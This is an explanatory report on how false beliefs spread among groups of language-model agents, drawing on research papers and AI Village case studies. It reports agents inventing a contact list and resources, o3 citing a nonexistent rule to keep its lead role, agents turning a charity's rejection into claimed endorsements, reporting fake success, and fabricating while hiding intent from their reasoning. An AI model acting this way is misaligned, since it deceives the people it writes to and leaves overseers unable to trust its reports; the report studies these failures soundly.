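# Shared false beliefs among language-model agents and how the confusion escalates

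## What a shared false belief among agents is

Groups of language-model agents sometimes come to share a false belief. One agent makes a claim that none of its evidence supports, another agrees, and the group then plans and spends as if the claim were true.

Suppose three agents do the purchasing for an office. The buying agent tells the other two that the paper supplier has agreed to hold last year's price until June. The stock agent replies that this is right, and good news. The budget agent says it will plan at the old price and order six months of paper on Friday. Each reply is reasonable given the message before it, but neither of the supplier's two emails in the log mentions a price. When the invoice arrives at the new rate, the budget agent complains to the supplier about a broken agreement.

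A shared false belief is a claim that two or more agents accept and act on even though the record contradicts it. The record is what the logs, files, ledger or simulator show happened, regardless of what the agents write about it. The supplier's promise is a phantom deal: the agents treat it as settled, but the record shows that nobody made it. The complaint is a misattributed betrayal, an accusation of bad faith against a party that did not break its word. The definition does not assume that groups make such errors more readily than single agents do, and the evidence on that question is mixed.

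This report uses "belief" as shorthand: an agent believes a claim when its messages and actions take the claim for granted, whatever goes on inside the model. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach. Each agent must accept a claim, reject it or say it is uncertain, and the paper treats a reported acceptance as the observable sign of belief.

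### Why an agent's past reaches it only as text

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each round, the model receives text and writes text that names an action, such as sending a message or opening a file. A program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model keeps no memory of its own between rounds, so it can use only what is in its context window, the text it works from at one time. Because the window is limited, a long-running agent needs some way to keep a shorter record of its past.

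In the AI Village, the research initiative AI Digest has run a group of agents since April 2025, each with its own computer and all in one group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent sees basic instructions from the organisers, a memory it has written for itself, and the latest chat messages and actions. About every 40 actions, the agent is prompted to write down whatever it wants to keep. This note is added to the end of its memory, and a new session starts in which the agent no longer sees the events the note describes. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it shorter. An agent can also ask another AI to answer a question from the transcript of the Village's full history, but it has to think of asking.

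Summaries tend to lose evidence before they lose conclusions. Anthropic advises keeping decisions and discarding redundant tool outputs when summarising a full context window, and it counts clearing old tool results among the safest ways to save space. This does save space, but the tool result is often the evidence (the email itself, the search that returned nothing), while the decision is the agent's interpretation of it. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay based on long observation of the Village, reports that agents often catch a mismatch within a session by going back to their action logs, but that "after enough summaries, only the conclusion survives". DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models in the Village, wrote of its next day: "I will trust that the bullet points capture the truth."

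The note "supplier holds price until June" reads the same whether the agent took it from an email or made it up. Messages have the same weakness, because a group chat shows who sent a message but not what the sender had read beforehand.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey, give a formal version. An agent cannot see the true state of the world directly, so it works from a belief state *b*, its running picture of that world. In a group, each agent updates its picture roughly as follows:

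*b*(next) = *L*( *b*, *m*, *a*, *q*, *r*, *o*, *g* )

Here *m* is the agent's updated memory, *a* its last action, *q* the messages from its neighbours, *r* the feedback from the environment, *o* its new observation and *g* its goal. The messages *q* enter this formula directly and also enter the survey's separate formulas for *m* and *o*. One unsupported sentence from a neighbour can therefore reach the new belief by three routes, and the formula has no term to show that all three have the same origin. The formula is only schematic, but it fits the Village reasonably well, where an agent may see a colleague's remark first in the chat and later in its own notes.

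### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that its evidence doesn't support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess on a hard exam. Training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, because a guess sometimes earns points, unlike a blank answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all of them wrong.

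Language models often give little sign that an answer is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a detail needed to identify what was being asked ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". An agent that has to answer a colleague about a meeting absent from its notes is in a similar position, though the study used quiz questions and ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

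Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a strict definition, in which the model echoes a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though it demonstrably knows the right answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the term to agents that debate one another, where it means excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), citing earlier work, attributes sycophancy largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer and, as a side effect, penalises dissent.

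The strict test does not quite fit the stock agent in the office, which had never read the supplier's emails and so had no correct answer to abandon. It had no basis for writing "this is right". A less agreeable model might well have sent the same reply, but one that had read the emails would not have.

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise (reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication). A communication hallucination is an exchange whose content is inaccurate, misleading or fabricated, typically because "incorrect information is shared as if reliable". In their example, a client asks for a "code review", and as agents pass the request along it becomes a "cold review", a "gold review" and finally an "old review". The category covers both true messages that get garbled, as in this example, and invented ones passed along intact, as among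 the office agents. It describes only the exchange, whereas a shared false belief also requires that the receivers accept the message and act on it. A shared false belief usually involves memory as well, which the survey treats separately. An agent that trusts its stored notes without checking them has a memorization hallucination.

### The steps of an episode

An episode can go through seven steps, though some stop early and the order can vary. For example, an agent may write a claim into its notes before anyone has agreed with it.

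1. A claim appears. Kozobarich describes agents that meet a gap in what they know, fill it with a plausible explanation and carry on with the invention as fact.

2. A peer confirms it, by agreeing or just by repeating it. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that false information can gain credibility through repeated validation. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise traces cascades of misinformation to agents that take a peer's output as a premise and to repetition that works as social reinforcement. Two agents that agree are two witnesses only if each has looked separately.

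3. An agent writes it down, in its memory notes or a shared document, where it outlasts the conversation.

4. The claim loses its provenance, that is, the information on where it came from and whether anyone checked it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, break provenance down into support status, source, evidence and transmission history. "The buying agent thinks the supplier agreed" becomes "supplier agreed".

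5. Agents act on it. They place orders, run searches, send complaints.

6. The actions leave traces that look like evidence. The order for six months of paper now sits in the files, and an agent that finds it there will assume that somebody had a reason to place it. Kozobarich makes the same point about Village agents whose logs of a hunt for a nonexistent document proved only that they had hunted.

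7. A correction succeeds or fails. In a Village game with secret saboteurs, the agents voted out a colleague named Claude Code after it suffered a technical failure. An organiser explained the next day that the failure was real. The agents let the vote stand, and one of them later put it in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Yu and colleagues reproduced much of this sequence in a small simulation. In the main set-up, five agents judged a false claim that a sixth agent had been instructed to promote. All six exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find and read as evidence. Without any interaction, the ten models tested accepted between 0 and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%,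 depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. In the test of remedies, sending a correction to every agent reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. Acceptance stayed high in a variant where the five judging agents published nothing, so the promoter's own articles and messages were enough in this experiment. This is a reason not to overstate the role of step 6.

### What the belief is about, and how it grows

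The false belief can be about an agreement, an event, a resource or a deadline. Its subject determines what the agents do next and which part of the record would show whether the belief is true.

When agents falsely believe another party has agreed to something, that party will later appear to break the agreement. The correspondence would show whether anyone agreed. A false event prompts agents to respond. In the same sabotage game, in which saboteurs had to slip a reference to an egg into the code, DeepSeek read the uneven indentation of GPT-5's code as a hidden egg message, and the Village voted GPT-5 out. The code held no such pattern. A false resource leads agents to search for something that does not exist, and the search has no natural end. In 2025, four Village agents tried to find a 93-person contact list that did not exist. A false deadline makes agents hurry, which leaves them less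 time to open the instructions and check the date. One claim can be of more than one kind. The paper price, for example, is an agreement that includes a deadline.

A shared false belief escalates when more agents come to hold it, its content becomes more extreme, or agents do more because of it.

The easiest kind of growth to measure is an increase in the number of agents that hold the belief. Yu and colleagues use the share of non-promoting agents that accept the claim in a given round. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of growth, in which a local hallucination becomes a collective false consensus as more agents reproduce and endorse it.

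For more extreme content, Cao and Dou offer a measure. They split each agent's output into separate factual statements and compute

unsupported detail = (statements that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports) ÷ (all statements)

In one experiment, five agents in a line, all running the same small open-weight model, passed along claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When the agents received only the text, the average share of unsupported detail rose from 0.207 after the first agent to 0.311 after the fifth. When each claim came with its provenance, the share never exceeded 0.021. The agents with provenance also worked with structured records instead of plain prose, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the format.

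Costlier action has no comparable measure. One has to check the ledger and the logs for hours, money, or messages sent to people outside the group. It can also increase while the other two stay the same. When the budget agent places its order, the belief has the same three holders and the same content as before, but the office now has to pay for six months of paper.

### Lies, wrong answers and attacks

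A speaker lies only if it has grounds to think its claim is false. A lie can start a shared false belief, but the agents that pass it on need not be lying. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents may keep relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver has left the group. In such experiments, "honest" describes the agent's instructions and, as Yu and colleagues point out, does not guarantee that its judgments are accurate.

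The best practical test is what the speaker's context window contained at the time. The case looks like deception if the buying agent's context included the supplier's refusal, and like hallucination if it included nothing about the supplier's answer. This test does not always settle the matter. In the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so, even after another agent produced the timestamped log. A saboteur has reason to deny it, but a confused agent would have written much the same thing. By the end of the day, the other agents had begun to doubt the log.

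A wrong answer to a quiz question is also different. If a group of agents argues its way to the wrong result in arithmetic, anyone can find the error by doing the sum, and usually nothing further happens because of it. Experiments on debate between agents mostly measure errors of this sort. They help explain why a peer confirms a claim but provide much less evidence about notes, traces or cost.

An attack by an outsider differs from an agent's own error in where the false claim comes from. Lin and colleagues reserve the term agent hallucination for errors that arise within the agent's own processing. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that does not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. Once a false claim is inside a group, the later steps can look identical in both cases, but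 the remedy at the point of entry differs.

Agents can also mistake a fault in their environment for an attack. In May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" on its computer in the Village. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) attributes the report to an almost certainly ordinary disk issue. Another model wrote this summary, which may contain errors. It mentions no other agent that accepted the story, so the false belief appears to have stayed with one agent.

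## AI Village, 2025: four agents search for a contact list that never existed

In June 2025, a false belief spread to every agent in the AI Village. o3, a model from OpenAI, told the other three agents about a mailing list of 93 people for an event they were organising. Nobody had compiled such a list. All four agents spent four days looking for it, while people in the chat told them it did not exist.

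### The Village in its first months

Adam Binksmith founded AI Digest, which runs the Village as a charity. Shortly after the event, he described the set-up in *The AI Village*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Four agents worked for two hours every weekday on Linux computers, which they controlled with a mouse and keyboard or text commands. Each also had a Google account for email and documents. Binksmith later wrote that, until August 2025, anyone watching on the website could post in the agents' group chat. Some visitors helped, while others sent the agents on random errands or trolled them.

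The agents' memory notes grew in smaller pieces than they do now, because an agent could add a line after each chat message or computer session. The tools Binksmith listed in the interview did not include the search of past transcripts that agents can use today. An agent could check only its files, its email and the recent chat to find out where a line in its notes had come from.

The agents also had to keep their goal in their notes, because the organisers announced it once, in the chat, and at that time did not repeat it in the standing instructions that each agent sees. Binksmith was struck that the agents still kept to their goal for a month, and a false line in the notes could last just as long.

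### An invented budget and an invented phone

The agents, with some steering, chose their own second goal, which was to write a story and hold an event for 100 people to celebrate it. Binksmith confirmed the goal in the chat on 15 May 2025. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) includes his message and a day-by-day narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors.

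The group started as o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 took the fourth place on 23 May, according to AI Digest's list of arrivals. Before then, o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was briefly in the group. It said the story draft was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. Binksmith told o4-mini not to make things up because it would confuse the other agents.

The agents wrote the story, called *Resonance*, with little trouble, but finding a venue took weeks. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the organisers' own account, o3 invented a budget in the first hours and began the venue search based on it. Binksmith put the invented budget at $2,000. The agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets, comparing wheelchair access and audiovisual equipment. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that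 it cost $7,500.

When the Oakland library did not answer the agents' emails, Opus decided that somebody should call. The agents could neither speak nor hear. Opus recognised that it could not make the call, and Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask for help, but o3 insisted that it was taking care of it. Binksmith recalled that o3 claimed at one point to be on the phone with his colleague Zach.

Both claims soon conflicted with reality. The venue quoted a price, and o3 never called a library. The imaginary budget still shaped the search for some time, and the organisers eventually told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

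### The empty file and the search

Sonnet then made a sign-up form and began to advertise the event on Twitter. At this point o3 brought up the list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack", a chat workspace that also didn't exist, and told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

The file's name included o3's claim, with the number, and suggested that somebody had exported the list from somewhere. An agent that came across the file would find the right name but no contents, as it would if the list had been lost, and the agents seem to have concluded that it had. When Binksmith stepped in, he had heard that they thought their sign-up form had received responses that had since been lost. This supposed loss was not part of o3's original claim about a list.

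All four agents joined the search. According to the AI-written narrative, they spent hours looking through Google Drive, and o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it is normally good evidence that the file exists, but a language model can write a string that looks like one without having a file.

Several people in the chat told the agents more than once that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with real addresses, but they belonged to the agents and the organisers' help desk. Sonnet did much the same but also included three venue contacts, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets.

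On Day 73, a Friday five days before the event, Binksmith wrote to the agents that the story of the lost responses was "categorically" incorrect. He thought it was in their memory because "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". AI Village's account reports only that the agents gave up after four days and recognised that the list had never existed. It doesn't attribute this to any particular message, though Binksmith's is the obvious candidate. Twenty-three people came to the event on 18 June.

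### o3's placeholders

The organisers' explanation for the list starts with o3's habit of making up plausible placeholders when it could not find real data, then later treating them as real. AI Village's November 2025 post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a test of this. The organisers gave o3 a fresh memory file and asked it to make a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up account name and password. When asked to build a personal website, again with a fresh memory, it invented a person, Alex Doe, as the subject. The organisers then compared the Village's models and found that o3 often invented such data and forgot that it was fake, while none of the others had the habit.

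The fresh memory matters because Binksmith had been unsure in the interview whether o3's inventions came from the model itself or had built up in its notes over months. o3 invented things even with empty notes, so the inventing, at least, comes from the model. The forgetting depends on the notes. The organisers hypothesised that a line such as "placeholder handle, replace later" loses "replace later" when the agent shortens its memory, which is a simple case of the loss of provenance described earlier.

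It is less certain that the mailing list began as a placeholder. No source shows o3 writing "93 contacts" as a stand-in, and the organisers wrote that it invented the list "for no apparent reason". Binksmith offered another guess about o3's inventions in general. Agents in the Village must start a computer session to look something up, and a model that tends to sound businesslike may report a result without doing so. If that happened here, o3 presented the list as real from the start, rather than forgetting that it was a placeholder.

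There is also no good evidence that o3 was lying. The organisers never found it expressing an intent to deceive, although they noticed that many of its false claims put it at the centre of a project. It had appointed itself the group's "ops lead", and when the agents voted on replacing it, o3 kept the post by citing a tie-breaking rule that did not exist. It is less clear what o3 would have gained by making up the mailing list.

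### Why the others believed it

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the year, blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief to every agent. The same team's earlier account instead attributes the spread to the other agents' tendency to take things at face value and then write the new "facts" into their memories. Making agents readier to disagree would help if they went along with o3 to be agreeable, but if they simply had no reason to doubt a colleague who mentioned a list, it would help only if it led them to ask where the list came from. The published accounts don't allow a firm choice between these explanations. Trust seems enough to explain the first day, but it explains the fourth less well, since by then the agents had seen repeated denials.

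o3's position in the group probably helped. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile covering its whole stay, has counts of the requests that agents made of one another. The others agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. This looks like deference to o3 until one reads the figures in the other direction. o3 agreed to all 51 requests that the others made of it. Agreement was nearly universal, and what distinguished o3 was how often it told others what to do. In a group where almost every request gets a yes, the agent that issues most of them has the most chances to spread its mistakes.

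But the group did not take up everything its members offered. Gemini had used an image model to make art for the story, far better than what ended up in the slides. It tried to paste a picture into the chat as text, which the chat cut off, then emailed one to all the agents, who ignored it. Gemini gave up, and the organisers recovered the art from its computer after the event. They wrote that they were still exploring why only some information entered the group's collective memory. One possible reason, though only a guess from two cases, is that o3's list arrived as a task for a named colleague, with a file to show for it, while Gemini's picture required nothing of anyone.

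### Why the corrections failed

In the same weeks, the agents corrected another of o3's claims quickly. Visitors had encouraged a public vote on who should lead the group, and o3 announced, without looking at the responses, that it had won. Sonnet opened them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the post. The agents could settle that question by checking the responses, but no single check could show that the mailing list did not exist. After each failed search, the list could still have been in another folder or another agent's account, and the empty file made it seem that there was something to find.

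The memory system also made it hard for people in the chat to correct the agents. A visitor's denial was a single message that dropped out of view as new ones arrived, but the line about the list was in each agent's notes and came back at the start of every session. For the denial to last, an agent had to add it to its notes, and even then the old line would remain until the agent next rewrote its memory. If any of the four left its notes uncorrected, it could bring the list back into the chat.

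The agents also couldn't easily tell whom to believe. The chat did not mark the organisers' messages as special, so the agents had to remember that Binksmith and Zach were in charge. Some visitors had tried to mislead them, and Opus kept a log in its memory of who was helpful and who was untrustworthy. When an agent's own notes mention a file, a stranger who insists that the file never existed is hard to tell from a prankster. Binksmith's message had two advantages over the earlier ones. It came from someone the agents had learned to rely on, and it explained how the false line had got into their notes, so they could accept the correction and still account for what they remembered.

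Kozobarich found that Village agents usually accept human corrections but may overrule those that contradict the group's recorded history. In the hunt mentioned earlier for a nonexistent document, the agents interpreted such a correction as gaslighting. One agent later wrote, in a history of the Village, that the group had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". That hunt lasted one day rather than four, and Kozobarich doesn't name the document, so it may well be a separate case from the contact list search.

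### What it cost

Tekofsky says the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. This agrees with "four days", because a Village day then lasted two hours. AI Digest counts 48 hours that the agents spent on the whole goal, so the search took about a sixth of that time.

The search probably ran from Day 70 to Day 73, a Tuesday to a Friday, which is exactly four working days. According to the organisers' account, o3 invented the list after the choice of a park, which the AI-written narrative places on Day 70, and Binksmith's message is from Day 73. However, the narrative mentions the list under Day 63, which would allow for nine working days. It also says that on Day 71 the agents were struggling to share a working link to their sign-up form, so perhaps not all of the eight hours went into the search.

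Meanwhile, people were signing up through the form. The agents thought they had no confirmed guests until Opus opened the responses two days before the event and found eight. Twenty-three people came, and it is unclear whether more would have come without the search. The search wasted hours in the last full week before the event, when invitations mattered most.

### o3's removal, and the agents that came after

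o3 stayed for another five months. In November 2025 the agents' goal was to start blogs, but most of them were repairing the software of one of o3's old projects. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, asked in the Village's public Discord channel why, and heard that o3 had "managed to somehow lure other agents into helping it". The organisers removed o3 at the end of that month. Tekofsky gives as the reason that it had spread hallucinated information repeatedly for months.

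In the same review, Tekofsky compares the models of early and late 2025. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated resources such as a phone and a budget and regularly abandoned its assigned goals for spreadsheets, but the later GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro often expressed despair and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at almost twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7, playing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 in a tournament and making 18 exhibits to its 8 for a digital museum.

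The finding on GPT-5.2 is encouraging but rests on little evidence. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, joined the Village only in November, so GPT-5.2 had at most a few weeks there by the end of the year, compared with o3's seven months. The Village also runs only one copy of each model with one set of notes, and Tekofsky warns that it provides examples of what can happen, not controlled measurements. Other agents were still inventing facts that autumn, when Claude agents emailed strangers about an endorsement that a charity had never given.

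Later agents seem to check more, with mixed results. In one case, an agent came to doubt something true because it trusted a colleague's mistaken report. On 27 November 2025, Opus 4.5 told the others that it had answered a comment from Davis on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought this meant Sonnet's own blog, searched there, and announced that the comment did not appear to exist. Opus correctly replied that the comment would be on Opus's post, and went to look. But it misread the page, concluded that it had hallucinated its reply, and published an essay about its own gullibility. A reader pointed out that the reply was there, and Opus corrected itself in the chat about an hour after Sonnet's announcement.

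In February 2026, the agents shared a belief that only administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. The belief appeared in 18 files of their handbook. According to AI Digest's timeline, Claude Opus 4.6 discovered the error, Binksmith confirmed it, and Opus switched the service on and spent several hours correcting the handbook. This belief was far easier to end than the one about the list because a single click could test it. Unlike in 2025, an agent also corrected the written copies.

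The organisers now usually put the strongest model from each leading developer in one chat room and all the others in a second, partly so that older models don't distract the newest ones. Binksmith reported that by June 2026 they had not needed to remove a disruptive agent for many months.

That month the stronger group was asked to organise another event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), whose narrative is again AI-written, mentions no invented resources, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. However, the organisers had given the agents a real $1,000 budget and a week of an experienced event organiser's time, so the agents had less need to invent resources. At the event, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents confidently identified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle.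 All three were guessing, but none adopted another's guess.

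## AI Village, 2025: a charity's rejection is retold as an endorsement

In late October 2025, Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, twice turned down a tool that agents in the AI Village had offered it. Within days, several agents were telling other organisations that Heifer had adopted the tool, and one wrote that Heifer was rolling it out worldwide. Two agents had the rejections in their own inboxes, whereas no single document could disprove the contact list that o3 had invented.

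### Two rejections and a message to the group

On 20 October the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page where people could check which benefit programmes they might qualify for, and the agents planned to promote it on Reddit. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and that may contain errors, Reddit blocked the agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro called for a switch to email, and by the end of 28 October the agents had written to more than 50 organisations.

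According to AI Village, Heifer was the only NGO that answered. One representative wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. The representative who wrote to Sonnet said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

Opus read Heifer's reply as a rejection. Sonnet noted in its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) that Heifer had declined but had engaged with the outreach, and concluded that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It then told the group that Heifer had "declined" the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that others already approve of a product.

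The agents made stronger claims in their emails. AI Village gives no times for the emails, so this table lists them roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest, which may not be the order in which the agents wrote them.

| Agent | What it claimed about Heifer | What this version added |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, to the group | Heifer "declined" the tool but "validated" it | A favourable review |
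| Sonnet 4.5, by email | Heifer finds the tool "valuable" | Praise |
| Sonnet 4.5, to the charity GiveDirectly | Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | A technical test |
| Sonnet 4.5, by email | The Senior Director tested the tool | A senior tester |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, by email | Heifer has fully adopted the tool | An agreement |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, by email | Much the same, and Heifer "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" | A specific use |
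| Opus 4.1, by email | Heifer "validated and deploying globally" | Worldwide use |

Haiku also invented one or two other NGOs that it said were about to start using the tool. GPT-5 sent only seven emails but repeated the Heifer claim too. Sonnet 4.5 said that Heifer had praised or tested the tool, while Haiku, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus described a nonexistent deal between Heifer and the agents.

The claim about loading speeds was based on a real test of the tool, but o3 had run it and Sonnet credited Heifer. The agents mixed up who had done what again on 27 November, when Opus 4.1 published a post answering a comment that a blog reader had addressed to Opus 4.5. The same day, Opus 4.5 came to doubt its own reply to that reader.

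The Village's published timeline, which an AI wrote, also repeats Sonnet's reading of the rejection. It mentions one polite decline from Heifer, "who had at least reviewed the screener". Nothing in the replies, as AI Village describes them, supports the claim that Heifer reviewed it. The timeline's author is the same model as the agent that started the claim, though it presumably worked from the logs, not that agent's notes. Binksmith announced in June 2026 that the transcripts were open to researchers, who can check the story there.

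### Why Opus 4.1 kept both versions

Opus 4.1's behaviour is the hardest to explain, because it had understood the rejection. The organisers found only two entries about Heifer in its memory notes. One recorded the rejection and the other recorded Sonnet's claim of social proof. Opus could see both entries whenever it wrote.

Because the memory system adds each new note after the old ones, Opus could write down the rejection after reading its email, write down Sonnet's report after reading the chat, and never compare the two.

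The entries also do not clearly conflict. A charity can decline a tool and still think well of it, and Sonnet had heard from a different representative, who might have been more enthusiastic. Opus's first emails included both the rejection and the social proof. AI Village finds this understandable, since Opus had no reason to expect Sonnet to be wrong.

This accounts for "validated" but not for "deploying globally", which neither entry supports and which the rejection rules out. AI Village suggests "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing, but that describes the puzzle more than it explains it. A more mundane possibility is that only one of the entries was useful for the pitch. Mentioning a satisfied partner helps persuade a charity and mentioning a refusal doesn't, so Opus could leave the rejection in its notes and write as if it were not there. Opus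 could probably also see its last few emails when it wrote the next one, so each exaggeration may have built on the one before. The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it.

Opus could have checked the claim by reopening one email, but no other agent questioned it, and Opus didn't need to reread the email to write pitches.

### A second campaign, without Heifer

The next goal offers a rough comparison. On 3 November the organisers asked the agents to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built a copy of Connections, a New York Times word puzzle, and emailed games journalists and podcast hosts about it. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another timeline by Sonnet 4.5, also lists schools and healthcare organisations' wellness programmes among the recipients. This time no agent started the campaign with a false report for the others to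 repeat.

The Claude agents made false claims anyway. According to AI Village, most were accurate at first and began making false claims after about 5 to 10 emails. Sonnet 4.5 did so from the start, claiming to have followed a channel called Wanderbots "for years", though by AI Digest's list of arrivals it had joined the Village about six weeks earlier. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and engagement figures. Haiku insisted that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed it.

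The game had had 25 visitors when the campaign ended. Haiku had been writing to healthcare organisations itself, and perhaps it came to describe those organisations in its emails as users of the game. Something similar had happened with Heifer.

The comparison suggests that Sonnet's message affected what the false claim was about more than how far it grew. Several agents named the same charity as a partner, which they would have had little reason to do without that message. For the game, each agent made up its own users. But both campaigns grew into claims of full adoption, and no false report had set this off in the second. AI Village also says that Sonnet 3.7 arrived at roughly Haiku's version of the Heifer story independently. If so, checking Sonnet's first message would have kept Heifer's name out of the emails but might not have stopped the agents from claiming that somebody had adopted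 their tool.

The agents shared a chat during both campaigns, and the organisers do not report whether one agent got the idea of imaginary users from another. The agents also kept their notes from the first campaign, which may have carried a habit of citing partners into the second. A cleaner test would give Heifer's reply to one agent with no colleagues and have it write fifty pitches. Tekofsky mentions a few runs in which a single agent pursued a Village goal alone, but reports how effective those agents were, not how truthful.

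Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were all truthful, and AI Village named it the most honest agent so far, but this is weak evidence that an agent could hear Sonnet's claim and stay accurate. If the AI-written timeline is right, Gemini couldn't get into its email for most of the Heifer campaign, so its seven emails may come mostly or entirely from the puzzle campaign, where it had no false claim to pass on. Seven is also few, since agents in the group often took 5 to 10 emails to go wrong, although GPT-5 went wrong within seven.

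Better evidence that agents embellish individually comes from tests in which they had no colleagues to mislead them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks that they could not fully complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file they were supposed to download did not exist. All 11 were prone to guessing, simulating a result or switching sources without saying so, and then reporting success. Several models created the missing file themselves. These agents were reporting to the user who had set the task, whereas the Village agents were writing to strangers, but the failure is similar in that agents without the result they were supposed to have produced something that looked like it.

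Peer influence matters more in the simulation by Yu and colleagues described earlier than it does here. Agents in that simulation rarely accepted false claims until they began to interact. They were judging claims that others promoted, whereas the Claude agents were doing the promoting themselves, and a bigger claim made their pitch more persuasive.

### Were the agents lying?

AI Village declined to call the false claims lies, on the grounds that nobody knows what the models intended. By November 2025, the organisers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not noticed a single case of an agent stating in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then lying.

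Tekofsky reports that a later, more systematic review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought found 64 cases, or about one summary in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. For example, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken. Agents in the Village do fabricate deliberately, but they rarely state that intent in their reasoning.

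The rate is a poor guide to what share of the agents' false claims were deliberate, because most of the 109,000 summaries presumably concern ordinary work with no false claim in it. It is also probably an undercount, because a summary can leave out a sentence from the full reasoning, and the full reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can use a hint without mentioning it may also be able to mislead without saying so in its reasoning.

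Tekofsky does not connect any of the 64 cases to Heifer, and lists the invented NGO partnerships among false claims that agents made without expressing any intent to deceive. The reasoning that AI Village quotes from the puzzle campaign is hard to interpret. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its engagement figures, its chain of thought read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives the purpose of the numbers but not their source. An agent planning to deceive might write that, but so might one filling in the usual parts of a pitch without considering whether the numbers existed.

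It helps more to ask what each agent had been told when it wrote. Sonnet 4.5 had Heifer's refusal and at first read too much into it, apparently by mistake, but its later claim about the Senior Director had no source. Haiku and Sonnet 3.7 had heard from Sonnet 4.5 that Heifer "declined" the tool, so their claim that Heifer had "adopted" it contradicted even that distorted report. Opus 4.1 had the rejection in its own notes throughout. Its first emails seem to reflect misplaced trust in another agent. Its later ones come closest to lying, although there is no sign that it considered the note and chose to ignore it.

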